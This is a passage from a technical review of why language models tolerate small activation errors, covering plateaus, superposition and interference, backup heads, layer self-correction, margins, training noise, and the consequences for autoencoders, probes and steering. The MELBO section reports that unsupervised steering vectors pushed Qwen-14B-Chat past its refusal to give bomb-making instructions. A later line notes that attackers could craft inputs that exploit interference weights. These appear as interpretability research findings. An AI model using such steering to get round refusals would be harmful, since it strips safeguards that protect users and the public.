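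Accidental cancellation is still unlikely to explain the whole result. Over many pairs, we should expect about as many positive cosines as negative ones, which would leave the median near 2, as in the controls, but the median for contrastive pairs was 2.30. The experiment only mixed each pair with positive signs. Repeating it with d₁ − d₂ in place of d₁ + d₂ would remove most of the doubt, because effects that cancel in one mixture reinforce each other in the other.

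If the models do favour single features, the small exponent suggests that most of the plateau has little to do with individual features. Suppose each feature produced its own response at layer 40, perpendicular to the others and proportional to the k-th power of the perturbation. The combined distance would follow the response model with p = 2k. A linear response gives p = 2, and p = 2.3 gives k = 1.15, which is much closer to linear than a plateau is. So either the candidates are quite impure or the flatness depends mainly on the total size of the perturbation, whatever features it contains. I think both are likely.

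### General robustness or a return to familiar activations

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might instead come from a general learned robustness, perhaps in the form of broad basins, or from later layers returning displaced activations to the manifold, the lower-dimensional surface where real activations lie. Neither mechanism has to work feature by feature. But the authors point out that the network still responds differently to candidate features than to the controls, and that this difference needs an explanation.

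A general mechanism could explain why the network responds more to single directions than to mixtures, if the basins themselves follow features. Finlayson and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 3 8B Instruct along the direction that separates refusals from compliant answers, where the activations of each lay in a separate basin. In Llama 3.1, English, Chinese and Greek text each occupied a separate basin, and the English one was the largest. A contrastive direction leads towards the basin for another kind of text, but a mixture may lead to a region between two basins, or to one that no real text occupies. The network could then respond more to single directions without correcting any individual feature. The map of the three languages covers mixtures of the English–Chinese and English–Greek directions. But Finlayson and colleagues did not compare how far activations must move along mixtures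 and single directions to leave the plateau, so we can't tell how much of the exponent the basins explain.

The existing data might help distinguish these possibilities. If the exponent depends on distance from realistic activations, it should be higher for pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, such as old age and Haskell code, than for pairs that often do. If the network corrects each feature separately, the plausibility of the pair should make little difference. For wealth and gender, which easily occur together, the exponent was 2.40, close to the mean for all pairs. This is only one pair, but it gives no evidence that plausible mixtures have a lower exponent.

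### From selectivity to superposition

In a post about the paper, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that they "cannot directly show that computation in superposition happens". They argue instead that computing in superposition requires feature-specific error correction, and that they found evidence of such correction. This argument can't rule out other causes of the same selectivity, even if the requirement holds, which is doubtful for short computations.

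A network with a separate dimension for every feature could easily produce an exponent far above 2, even though its features don't interfere. If the network clamps each feature separately, a perturbation has an effect only when its projection onto some feature crosses a threshold, so the boundary is close to a square.

The argument about quadratic forms proves that p = 2 can't favour more directions than there are dimensions, but p > 2 is compatible with any number of features, including a small one. To use the exponent as evidence of superposition, researchers would have to find more favoured directions than dimensions, and the experiment tested only 33 contrastive directions in a model with thousands of dimensions. To show that interference causes p > 2, they would have to vary the interference, for example by measuring p in trained networks of different widths.

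### A high exponent does not identify a feature

If the network favours only its features, searching for directions with a high exponent should find those features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments and found high-exponent directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient. The network apparently also favours directions that researchers don't recognise as features, which weakens the link between the exponent and *feature-specific* correction.

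*In search of natural features*, a post by a co-author of the construction with correction layers, reports a similar pattern using a different measure. The post calls the June paper one of the first really strong pieces of evidence that SAE directions are natural to the model. The post's measure compares how strongly an MLP amplifies small changes along a direction when the activation's component in that direction is large and when it is small. A linear layer scores zero, and a layer that amplifies signals more than noise scores above zero.

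In a version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm, SAE directions scored higher on average than the activations of real text, but they were not close to local maxima. Repeatedly adjusting each of more than 100,000 activations to raise its score made them all converge on the same four directions, which were related to the word "the", spaces, the middles of words and abstract nouns. These results are preliminary, and the exact set of maxima depends on details of the method. They suggest that MLPs respond to SAE directions somewhat as they would to signals, as the exponent also indicates, but that the directions MLPs amplify most selectively are much coarser than the features in theories of superposition.

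A later experiment casts doubt on whether an exponent above 2 is necessary. Ferreira da Silva reports working with Heimersheim to apply the test to the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a technique from Anthropic that assigns each token a direction in activation space. They used 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words in Qwen3.6-27B, at layer 36 of 64. The J-lens directions tested as non-features, while contrastive directions in the same model passed, so the choice of model and layer probably doesn't explain the result. English words were harder to test because their directions overlapped too much, and only one pair met the usual overlap limit of 0.1.

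The result is awkward because the J-lens seems to work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicates the technique's core claims in the same Qwen model and describes it as useful for accessing the intermediate concepts in a model's computation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim lowered their confidence in both the J-lens and their own test.

This may not be a contradiction, because the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction in which the network stores it. When features overlap, a good readout tilts away from the directions of other features to reduce interference. A perturbation along that readout therefore also contains small negative amounts of those features, so the network may respond to it as a mixture even though the readout works well.

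## Other explanations for the robustness

Language models tolerate some errors in their activations, and they seem to respond slightly more to single features than to mixtures. Interference could explain both results, but so could other causes. For example, a network with backup mechanisms also tolerates damage, and a network that has to choose between discrete answers is also insensitive to small changes. Each of these alternative explanations differs from the interference explanation in at least one prediction.

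### Backup components

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled whole attention layers in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, one at a time, by replacing the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's original top answer. After they disabled a layer that had supported the answer, a later attention layer often added more than before. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, this increase and changes in the later MLPs together made up for about 70% of the loss.

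Part of this response comes from late MLPs, which often lower the score of the top answer and lower it less when the layer that supports the answer is missing. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, although no backup has taken over the head's function. At layer 23, this effect accounted for almost all of the response McGrath and colleagues measured.

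Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead disabled single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as a head's contribution to the score minus the drop in the score when that head is disabled. If a head contributed 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

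Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no later attention layer or MLP could compensate. There it comes from normalisation. Before the output step, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. A head that supports the answer usually points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which makes all the remaining contributions larger. If the head contributed c to a score of s, the score changes by about

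(S/S′ − 1)s − (S/S′)c.

With s = 15, c = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in length offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation accounts for 30%, which they describe in one place as a share of the head's contribution and in another as a share of the repair. The rest comes from learned weights, often those of a few neurons that subtract less when the head is missing. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases studied. The neurons that do this vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens.

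Normalisation and backup heads don't help much against interference. Noise spread over many directions is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so noise half as long as the activation lengthens it by about 12%. Normalisation then shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Backup heads respond when information is missing, but interference distorts information that is still there, and it does so for every component that reads the same directions.

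### Deleting and swapping layers

Redundancy extends to whole layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy without further training. The main exception was the first layer, without which the predictions collapsed. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the order of some operations hardly matters.

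Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections partly explain the robustness. Information in the residual stream can skip any layer, so training can build many short paths that don't depend on one another. Deeper models have more such paths, and they were also more robust.

A related idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, could explain actual error correction. It holds that the residual stream contains a draft of the model's prediction, which each layer updates to bring it closer to the right answer. If an earlier layer's output is wrong or missing, a later layer can still fix the draft. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this, including attention heads that contribute less when their own output is already in the stream. But some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token, don't seem to have backups, and known circuits in which one head depends on another fit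 the hypothesis poorly.

Iterative inference predicts that later layers correct errors that change the draft prediction. If interference is the cause of the robustness, later layers should also correct errors in intermediate features that don't directly affect the next token. Redundancy predicts that networks wide enough to have spare capacity should tolerate more damage, because backups take up capacity and these networks should have more of them. Interference instead predicts more correction in networks where features are more crowded.

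### Layers that correct their neighbours

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour that looks much more like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. Vectors from layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average.

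The second layer responds directly to the first. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled the first layer's contribution, the second layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the second layer often added some of it back. This behaviour is learned, since it was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and began to appear by 21%. MLPs seem to do most of the correcting.

The cancellation is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the second layer responds to small changes along different directions. A response of −1 cancels the change completely, 0 leaves it unchanged, and a positive response strengthens it. For the 50 directions that made up the largest parts of the first layer's contribution, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5. In pairs of layers that didn't oppose each other, they clustered around 0.

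Interference correction should remove many small errors, but these 50 directions are the largest parts of what the first layer added. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They didn't test this directly.

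The paper's comparison of tokens fits the idea that corrections remove wrong candidates, but it doesn't rule out interference. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had 12.4 corrections on average and the token "sustainability" had 7.6. Numbers and punctuation also had many, and the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of earlier text. The meaning of line breaks, numbers and punctuation depends heavily on context, so there may be more wrong candidates to remove. But a token that gathers more information from its context may also have more active features, and therefore more interference.

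The directions that layers correct would be better evidence of whether the layers are removing wrong candidates or interference. A correction that removes wrong candidates should consist mainly of a few recognisable features that the context rules out, while one that removes interference should consist of small amounts of many unrelated features.

About 3,000 of the 4,096 directions in the Llama analysis had negative responses, so a layer partly opposes most small disturbances, whatever their origin. The total error may not shrink, because the layer can add new errors along other directions while cancelling part of a disturbance along its original one. Opposition between neighbours also can't be necessary for plateaus, because GPT-2 models lack it and Heimersheim and Mendel discovered plateaus in GPT-2 Small. The relative errors that Basu and colleagues measured also shrank more consistently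 in GPT-2 Small than in newer models.

### Definite answers and wide margins

Training can make networks that choose between discrete answers robust to small errors even if their features never interfere. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and the correct token's score is higher by m. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.127 for a lead of 2 and 0.018 for a lead of 4. Training therefore favors a larger lead, which makes small errors less likely to change the answer. When similar inputs need different answers, the network has to turn a small difference into a large one, which it can do by stretching the space between them.

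Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measured this stretching. (They republished the work in 2026 as *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*) If J is the matrix of a hidden layer's responses to small changes in each input, the layer magnifies a small region around the input by a factor of

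√det(JᵀJ).

In the simplest experiment, a network received the two coordinates of a point and had to decide which side of a wavy line the point was on. Before training, the magnification had no clear relation to the line. After training, it was larger near the line than elsewhere. In a network with three hidden layers, this difference grew from one layer to the next.

The plateaus in language models also sharpen with training and depth, but this network had only two inputs, two possible answers and, in one version, 250 hidden neurons, so it did not have to store more features than it had dimensions. The experiment is good evidence that a network can develop flat regions with sensitive boundaries for reasons other than interference.

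The same pattern appeared in a 34-layer image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The magnification followed the network's predictions, since it was high even at boundaries around wrong predictions but not between three correctly classified images of the same class. Training with labels wasn't necessary, since one of two methods that learn from unlabelled images also produced the pattern, though the other showed no clear sign of it.

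For images, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues mostly measured magnification along straight lines between two pictures or on planes through three. Most of these points are unrealistic blends, so some of the sensitivity could come from the inputs being unlike the training data. As a partial check, they used an existing dataset of ambiguous digits made by a generative model and found higher magnification on average for ambiguous digits than for clear ones.

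If wide margins cause the plateaus in language models, the edge of a plateau should lie where the model's answer changes. Feature-by-feature correction should also produce steps where one feature crosses its threshold but the answer stays the same. The gentle curves that Janiak and colleagues found between prompts ending in the same token fit the margin explanation, but those prompts already had similar activations. A small network with continuous outputs would be a clearer test. It makes no discrete choice, so the margin explanation predicts no plateaus, whereas interference should still favour flat responses around zero for absent features.

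### Noise that fades in image networks

Noise can also fade without thresholds. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, added random noise to the input of individual layers in VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise vector was 10% as long as the layer's normal input, and its relative size fell rapidly as it passed through later layers.

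Their explanation starts with a single weight matrix M. If it amplifies some directions much more than others, and real activations lie mostly along those directions, the signal passes through well. Random noise is spread over all directions, so most of it gets little amplification. For an input x, they measure a matrix's sensitivity to noise by

‖M‖²‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of its squared weights. Imagine a layer with 1,000 dimensions that passes on ten directions at full strength and shrinks the other 990 to a tenth. If the signal lies within the ten, noise that is 10% as long as the signal before the layer is only 1.4% as long after it.

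This mechanism can't remove interference from a crowded layer, because the features use all the available directions. But it may explain some results that look like error correction. Lee and Heimersheim found that perturbations in uniformly random directions affected GPT-2 less than perturbations in directions matched to the statistics of real activations. We would expect this if the network mostly responds to the directions along which real activations vary.

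A purely linear mechanism can't explain the plateaus, however, because its output has no flat regions or sudden jumps. VGG-19 also contains ReLUs, so thresholds may account for some of the fading there.

Arora and colleagues wanted to explain why large networks work on new data. If later layers suppress noise, they will also suppress most of the error from replacing an earlier layer with a simpler approximation. A network that can be compressed this way has fewer effective parameters, which limits how much it can overfit. Their proof applied only to the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended it to the original network.

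Noise stability helps to guarantee good performance on new data, but the proof doesn't show that training tends to produce it. Arora and colleagues also cite experiments in which tolerance of internal noise rose with performance on new data and was absent from networks trained on random data. This counts slightly against interference as the main cause, because a network that memorises random data has many unrelated facts to store, so its features probably interfere too. But such a network may also have thin margins, which could hide any noise correction it has learned.

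A more recent analysis explains a different kind of robustness without reference to superposition. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on images with random pixels replaced by noise. Networks trained with 80% of the pixels replaced still classified about 70% or more of clean test images correctly on all three datasets tested.

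For very wide networks and very heavy noise, they derived the rule that the network learns. It compares a test image with the average training image of each class and chooses the closest match. Noise that differs from image to image largely cancels in these averages. With N training images of d pixels each, C classes and a share p of the pixels replaced, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is proportional to

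(1 − p)√(Nd/C).

If only half as many pixels survive, the network needs four times as many images to compensate.

Later layers don't have to remove noise from activations here, because the averaging happens over training examples. We can therefore infer little about activation plateaus from this result, but it shows that a network can learn well from noisy data without learning to remove noise.

### Noise during training

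When Tahmassebpur and colleagues also corrupted the test images, the networks did best if the training images had been corrupted to about the same degree. If this carries over to activations, networks should cope best with the kinds of error they met during training. Interference is one such error, but ordinary training can include others:

- **Gradient noise.** Training usually estimates each update from a small batch of examples, so the weights keep fluctuating. This favours solutions that survive small changes to the weights, much like the preference for flat solutions in singular learning theory.
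- **Dropout.** This disturbs the activations directly and rewards networks that can do without any one neuron.
- **Low-precision arithmetic.** Large models often train with 16-bit numbers. In the common bfloat16 format, rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%.

The table shows the typical error in reading an absent feature after a single disturbance, using the earlier example of 20 active features in 1,000 dimensions.

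| Source of error | Typical error in a reading |
|---|---|
| Rounding activations to bfloat16 | less than 0.001 |
| Rounding to an 8-bit format with errors of up to 6% | less than 0.01 |
| Random changes to the reading weights, 10% of their typical size | 0.014 |
| Switching off 10% of the activations and scaling up the rest | 0.047 |
| Interference | 0.14 |

In this example, interference is three times as large as the error from dropout and at least 250 times as large as the error from bfloat16 rounding. Rounding to 16 bits is therefore an unlikely cause of plateaus. But the comparison depends on how crowded the network is, which nobody knows for a language model. With two active features instead of 20, all the errors shrink by the same factor, but they are also less likely to cross a threshold.

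Random noise may promote tolerance more than interference of the same size. Training can arrange the features to reduce predictable errors such as interference, but this doesn't work against random noise, so the network has to become tolerant in general.

Dropout is the alternative explanation with the most evidence. GPT-2 models were trained with dropout, and Lad and colleagues suspect that this is one reason deleting a layer harms them less than it harms Pythia models. Another possible reason is that GPT-2's layers have fewer parameters, so deleting one does less damage. Dropout may also help to explain why errors affect GPT-2 Small so little.

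But dropout isn't necessary for either backups or plateaus. The researchers who first reported backup heads, in GPT-2 Small, thought dropout might have caused them, but McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without it. Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, which would favor backups as dropout does. They call this a conjecture and mention superposition as another possible cause.

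The perturbation studies of language models used models that were already trained, so they didn't vary the training noise. Experimenters could vary training noise and crowding separately in small networks. If training noise is the main cause, a crowded network trained on full batches, at high precision and without dropout should have little tolerance of perturbations. Adding noise should also increase tolerance even in an uncrowded network. If interference is the main cause, the crowded network should become tolerant without added noise.

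### Which causes predict which observations

Three observations about language models help compare these causes: plateaus sharpen during training, they disappear when experimenters freeze the MLPs, and candidate features have a slightly larger effect than their mixtures. In the table below, "yes" means a cause predicts the observation, "allows" means it fits both the observation and its absence, and "no" means it gives no reason to expect the observation.

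The definite-answers explanation is compatible with the role of the MLPs but doesn't predict it, because attention also contains a function that levels off at both ends and could have produced plateaus. It is also compatible with a preference for single features, because a feature direction may lead to a different answer sooner than a mixture does. The entry for backup components and the MLPs is "no" because attention heads provide many of the backups, so freezing attention should have had a larger effect than it did.

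We would expect the same three observations whether the robustness came from interference or from noise in the activations during training, so we can't use them to determine which is the cause. Both spread small errors over many directions, and a network can filter out either kind of error with thresholds in its MLP neurons while still responding to single features.

| Cause | Plateaus sharpen with training | MLPs create them | Single features have more effect than mixtures |
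|---|---|---|---|
| Interference between features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise in activations during training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preference for flat solutions, including through gradient noise | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| Definite answers and wide margins | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| Layers that correct their neighbours | Yes | Yes | Allows |
| Backup components | Allows | No | Allows |
| Linear fading of noise | No | No | No |

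## What error tolerance implies for interpretability and steering

Interference, training noise and wide margins could each explain why language models tolerate errors, and existing experiments can't distinguish between them. Many practical consequences are the same in every case. If small changes to an activation barely affect the output, a weak intervention will have little effect and a rough description of the activation may be good enough. Interference matters mainly for questions about how many features a network has and which of its weights are useful.

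### Features that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model itself uses the property, since even a wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a successful probe may be weak evidence of use, even if its direction explains 80% of the variance.

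They suggest that the same effect could explain why probes can read arbitrary XORs of two concepts from language models. (An XOR is true when exactly one of the two concepts is present.) For on–off features a and b,

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b),

so if a probe can read both features and their AND, it can read the XOR too. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million XORs, and a model is unlikely to use more than a tiny fraction of them.

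Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares autoencoders trained on Pythia models with ones trained on copies that have random weights. In many settings, the two scored about equally well on reconstruction and on automatic measures of interpretability. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the model learned the features.

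None of this requires error tolerance or superposition. A random layer makes ANDs readable even if every input feature has its own dimension. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Error tolerance matters in such tests because a small change to a feature the model uses may have no effect. A null result is therefore informative only if the experimenter has also tried larger changes.

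### When weak activations matter

If later layers respond to a feature only above a threshold, an explanation can leave out readings below it. Hänni and colleagues recommend adding a filter to sparse autoencoders that sets values between −ε and ε to zero and leaves all others unchanged. A ReLU with a negative bias also removes small values, but it shrinks the large ones. With a cutoff of 0.3, the ReLU turns a reading of 0.5 into 0.2, whereas the filter keeps it at 0.5. Hänni and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that autoencoders with a one-sided version of the filter work better than those with a ReLU.

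This advice applies to noise from any source, but their advice about autoencoder size depends on computation in superposition. They expect that a network can store and compute with roughly d² features in d dimensions, so they recommend that the number of features in an autoencoder grow with the square of the model's width. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, that would be about 17 million features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A network that computes fewer functions than it has neurons would need far fewer.

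Dropping weak activations is safe only if later layers filter each of them separately. If a neuron adds up ten features with readings of 0.1, it receives a full unit. The response model that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted to Gemma gives an idea of how much this could matter. In that model, changing 100 equally important features by 0.1 each has the same effect as changing one of them by

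0.1 × 100^(1/p).

This is 1.0 for p = 2 and 0.46 for p = 3. For the typical measured exponent of 2.3, it is 0.74, so the weak activations have a substantial combined effect even though each is negligible alone. They matter less if the exponent for Gemma's true features is higher, which is likely.

The same issue arises for neurons. Nick Cammarata argues in an essay that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought, partly because their weak activations matter less. Heimersheim is withholding judgement until a technical report appears, and worries that a neuron's most strongly activating inputs give a plausible but incomplete account of what it does.

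### How accurate an explanation has to be

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces an activation exactly. If later layers tolerate small errors, the difference might not matter, and researchers can check this by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and running the rest of the model. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) ran this test on GPT-2 Small with about two million tokens. For comparison, Gurnee replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as the reconstruction was. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence.

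Whether a network tolerates an error depends on the error's direction as well as its size. The plateau around an activation may be wide in most directions but narrow in the directions of the autoencoder's errors.

Gurnee's random points were a misleading comparison because their errors were spread evenly over all directions, including many that later layers hardly use. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test with an improved baseline, using the difference between two other activations as the error. The effects were then generally much closer to those of the reconstructions. They were nearly the same in layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers.

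So the autoencoder's errors are roughly as harmful as ordinary differences between activations. This makes them less mysterious, but they can still be a problem, because later layers may respond to them as they would to a real change in the input. The errors are also systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders also make large errors in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Correction that relies on many independent errors cancelling out may not remove these errors.

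Researchers can also use the model's error tolerance when they train the autoencoder. An end-to-end autoencoder learns to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, so its reconstructions can contain errors that have little effect on the predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations towards and past the reconstructions of such autoencoders, the predictions changed little up to a distance of about 50 and then changed sharply. The average distance between two real activations in that layer is 82, so these errors can be large without changing the predictions much.

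However, the features these autoencoders found did not influence the output more than those of ordinary autoencoders, and one kind had the least influence of the three kinds tested. Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite. They tentatively suggest that these features' directions are spread more evenly over the space and so overlap less with the directions that matter.

A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of autoencoder on synthetic data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features.

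Error tolerance makes it harder to notice when an explanation of a network leaves out a feature. Suppose the omitted feature has a reading of 0.2 on some input, and a later layer resets that reading to zero. The explanation predicts the right output on this input, but it may fail on another where the reading is 1. Researchers therefore need to test explanations on inputs where the omitted features are strongly active, whether the tolerance comes from interference or from something else.

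### Weights that connect unrelated features

Interference causes a problem for researchers who try to read a circuit from the weights, even if they have the right features. Suppose one component writes feature i into the residual stream along the direction wᵢ, and a later component reads feature j along rⱼ. The effective connection between them, called a virtual weight, is rⱼ·wᵢ. If the directions overlap, the virtual weight is rarely zero, even when the features are unrelated.

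With 10,000 features on each side and 1,000 dimensions, there are 100 million virtual weights. Even if all of them came from random overlaps, about 160,000 would exceed 0.1 in magnitude. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and define them in two main ways: by comparing the observed weights with those the network would have if it had enough dimensions, and by removing a virtual weight to see whether the loss rises. If the loss doesn't rise, the weight was useless or harmful.

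Their first example is the toy storage model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful connections run from each feature to itself. When they trained the model twice from different random starting points, these connections were strong both times, but the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated. In a harder version, where the network had to approximate a more complex set of connections, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. They suggest that interference weights may be the fundamental obstacle to understanding a network's circuits in general, rather than its behaviour on one input.

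Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with an approximation that uses 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, then wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

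One of these weights connects the token "IN" to "utions". It is the largest direct connection from "IN" to any output, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. The model tolerates this interference without any layer correcting it. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model still predicts the final "E" after "IN" because its other components outweigh the effect of this connection.

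Turner and colleagues scored each weight by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Almost all the weights with the largest effects were helpful, but those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the interference didn't leave a simple circuit. In a random sample, 48% of the weights helped on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights would keep 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. They suspect that a better set of features would help more than a better filter.

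Interference weights exist because features share dimensions. They clutter circuits whether or not the network also learned to correct errors, and whatever caused it to learn this. If later layers removed the effects of these weights, researchers would have a better reason to ignore them, at least on ordinary text. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. An attacker could choose an input on which the effects of many of these weights add up, and a circuit diagram that omits them would not predict the result.

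### Finding features by their effects

Since a network ignores most small changes, a small change that it doesn't ignore may reveal a direction it uses. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, turned this idea into the search method MELBO. In its simplest form, the method looks for a vector θ of fixed length R that maximises

‖g(a + θ) − g(a)‖,

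where a is an activation in an early layer and g(a) is the resulting activation in a later one. Gradient ascent from different random starting points finds different vectors. It can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, which makes the results more diverse.

The method can work with a single prompt. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat using a prompt that asked how to make a bomb. Most only made the model rephrase its refusal, but some made it give instructions, either real ones or ones for a fantasy game. In a smaller model, a vector trained on one arithmetic problem raised accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

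Mack and Turner found that the length R mattered a great deal. In most cases, an intermediate length gave fluent and varied text, avoiding the two failures they had feared, that short vectors would do nothing and long ones would produce gibberish. Random vectors of the same intermediate length changed little beyond the wording. Mack and Turner attribute these results to the noise stability of deep networks, so the method needs error tolerance but not interference.

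Another advantage of measuring sensitivity, according to Heimersheim, is that it depends more on what the model has learned than on what a dataset happens to contain. Heimersheim thinks a complete list of the features active at a given moment could be close enough to mind-reading to give substantial confidence in a model's alignment. Making that list would require a measure that singles out true features, and sensitivity alone doesn't seem to do so. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes starting from a MELBO vector that makes a model write code and searching for perpendicular vectors with similar effects. The model is unlikely to have over 800 separate features for writing code. Perhaps many different changes in an early layer lead to the same basin in later layers, in which case the search finds vectors that trigger the behaviour without finding the feature behind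 it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried searching for a high exponent instead, meaning directions that affect the network more than their mixtures do. The search turned up directions that Heimersheim calls pathological. One likely reason is that such a search favours pairs of directions whose effects on a later layer partly cancel, which raises the exponent even in a linear network. If the two effects are equally large and c is the cosine between them, an even mixture needs a larger push by a factor of

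1/√(1 + c).

For c = −0.5, the factor is 1.41, which is what the response model predicts for an infinite exponent.

A search that also tested the difference of the two directions would avoid this. In a linear network, the difference needs a push of 1/√(1 − c), so at least one of the two mixtures is always as effective as a single direction.

Another weakness is that the exponent does not measure how strongly the network responds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that some directions affected the predictions up to about 70 times as much as others, and a direction with hardly any effect can still have a high exponent. They propose trying the search on the denoising network, where the true features are known.

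### Why weak steering fails and strong steering is abrupt

To steer a model, an experimenter adds a vector αv to its activations, where v is a direction such as "refuse the request" and α is the strength. Suppose v raises the reading of an absent feature from 0 to α, and the next layer applies the two-ReLU clamp. Below a strength of 0.25, steering has no effect. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the output rises from 0 to 1, and beyond that it stays at 1. If n layers each apply the clamp, the output rises only between

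0.5 − 1/2^(n+1) and 0.5 + 1/2^(n+1).

With five layers, this range runs from 0.484 to 0.516, so increasing the strength by less than 7% takes the feature from fully off to fully on.

An average over many inputs hides this jump. If the feature's reading before steering varies between inputs with a spread of 0.14, some inputs cross the threshold earlier than others:

| Strength | Output after one clamp, starting from 0 | Output after five clamps, starting from 0 | Inputs pushed past 0.5 |
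|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 76% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 98% |

The average response rises smoothly, although almost every input responds all or nothing. This may be one reason for the pattern described in Braun's (2026) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering works on average, but the size of its effect varies across samples, and it is unreliable for many behaviours.

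Linear extrapolation also fails when there is a threshold. An experimenter who tries strengths of 0.1 and 0.2 sees no effect and would predict none at 1, where the feature is fully on. Extrapolating from the steep part overestimates the output. A single clamp has a slope of 2 at a strength of 0.5, so a linear estimate gives an output of 1.5 at a strength of 1, but the output never exceeds 1.

Some methods for designing steering vectors rely on a linear approximation. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses A(h)Δh to estimate how an MLP's output changes when its input h shifts by Δh, where the matrix A(h) describes the MLP's response to small changes around h. The neglected terms grow with the square of the shift, so a shift ten times as large makes them about ten times as large relative to the predicted effect. The paper therefore advises keeping the shifts small. However, the approximation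 is accurate well inside a plateau, where steering has little effect, and becomes unreliable near the edge, where the behaviour changes.

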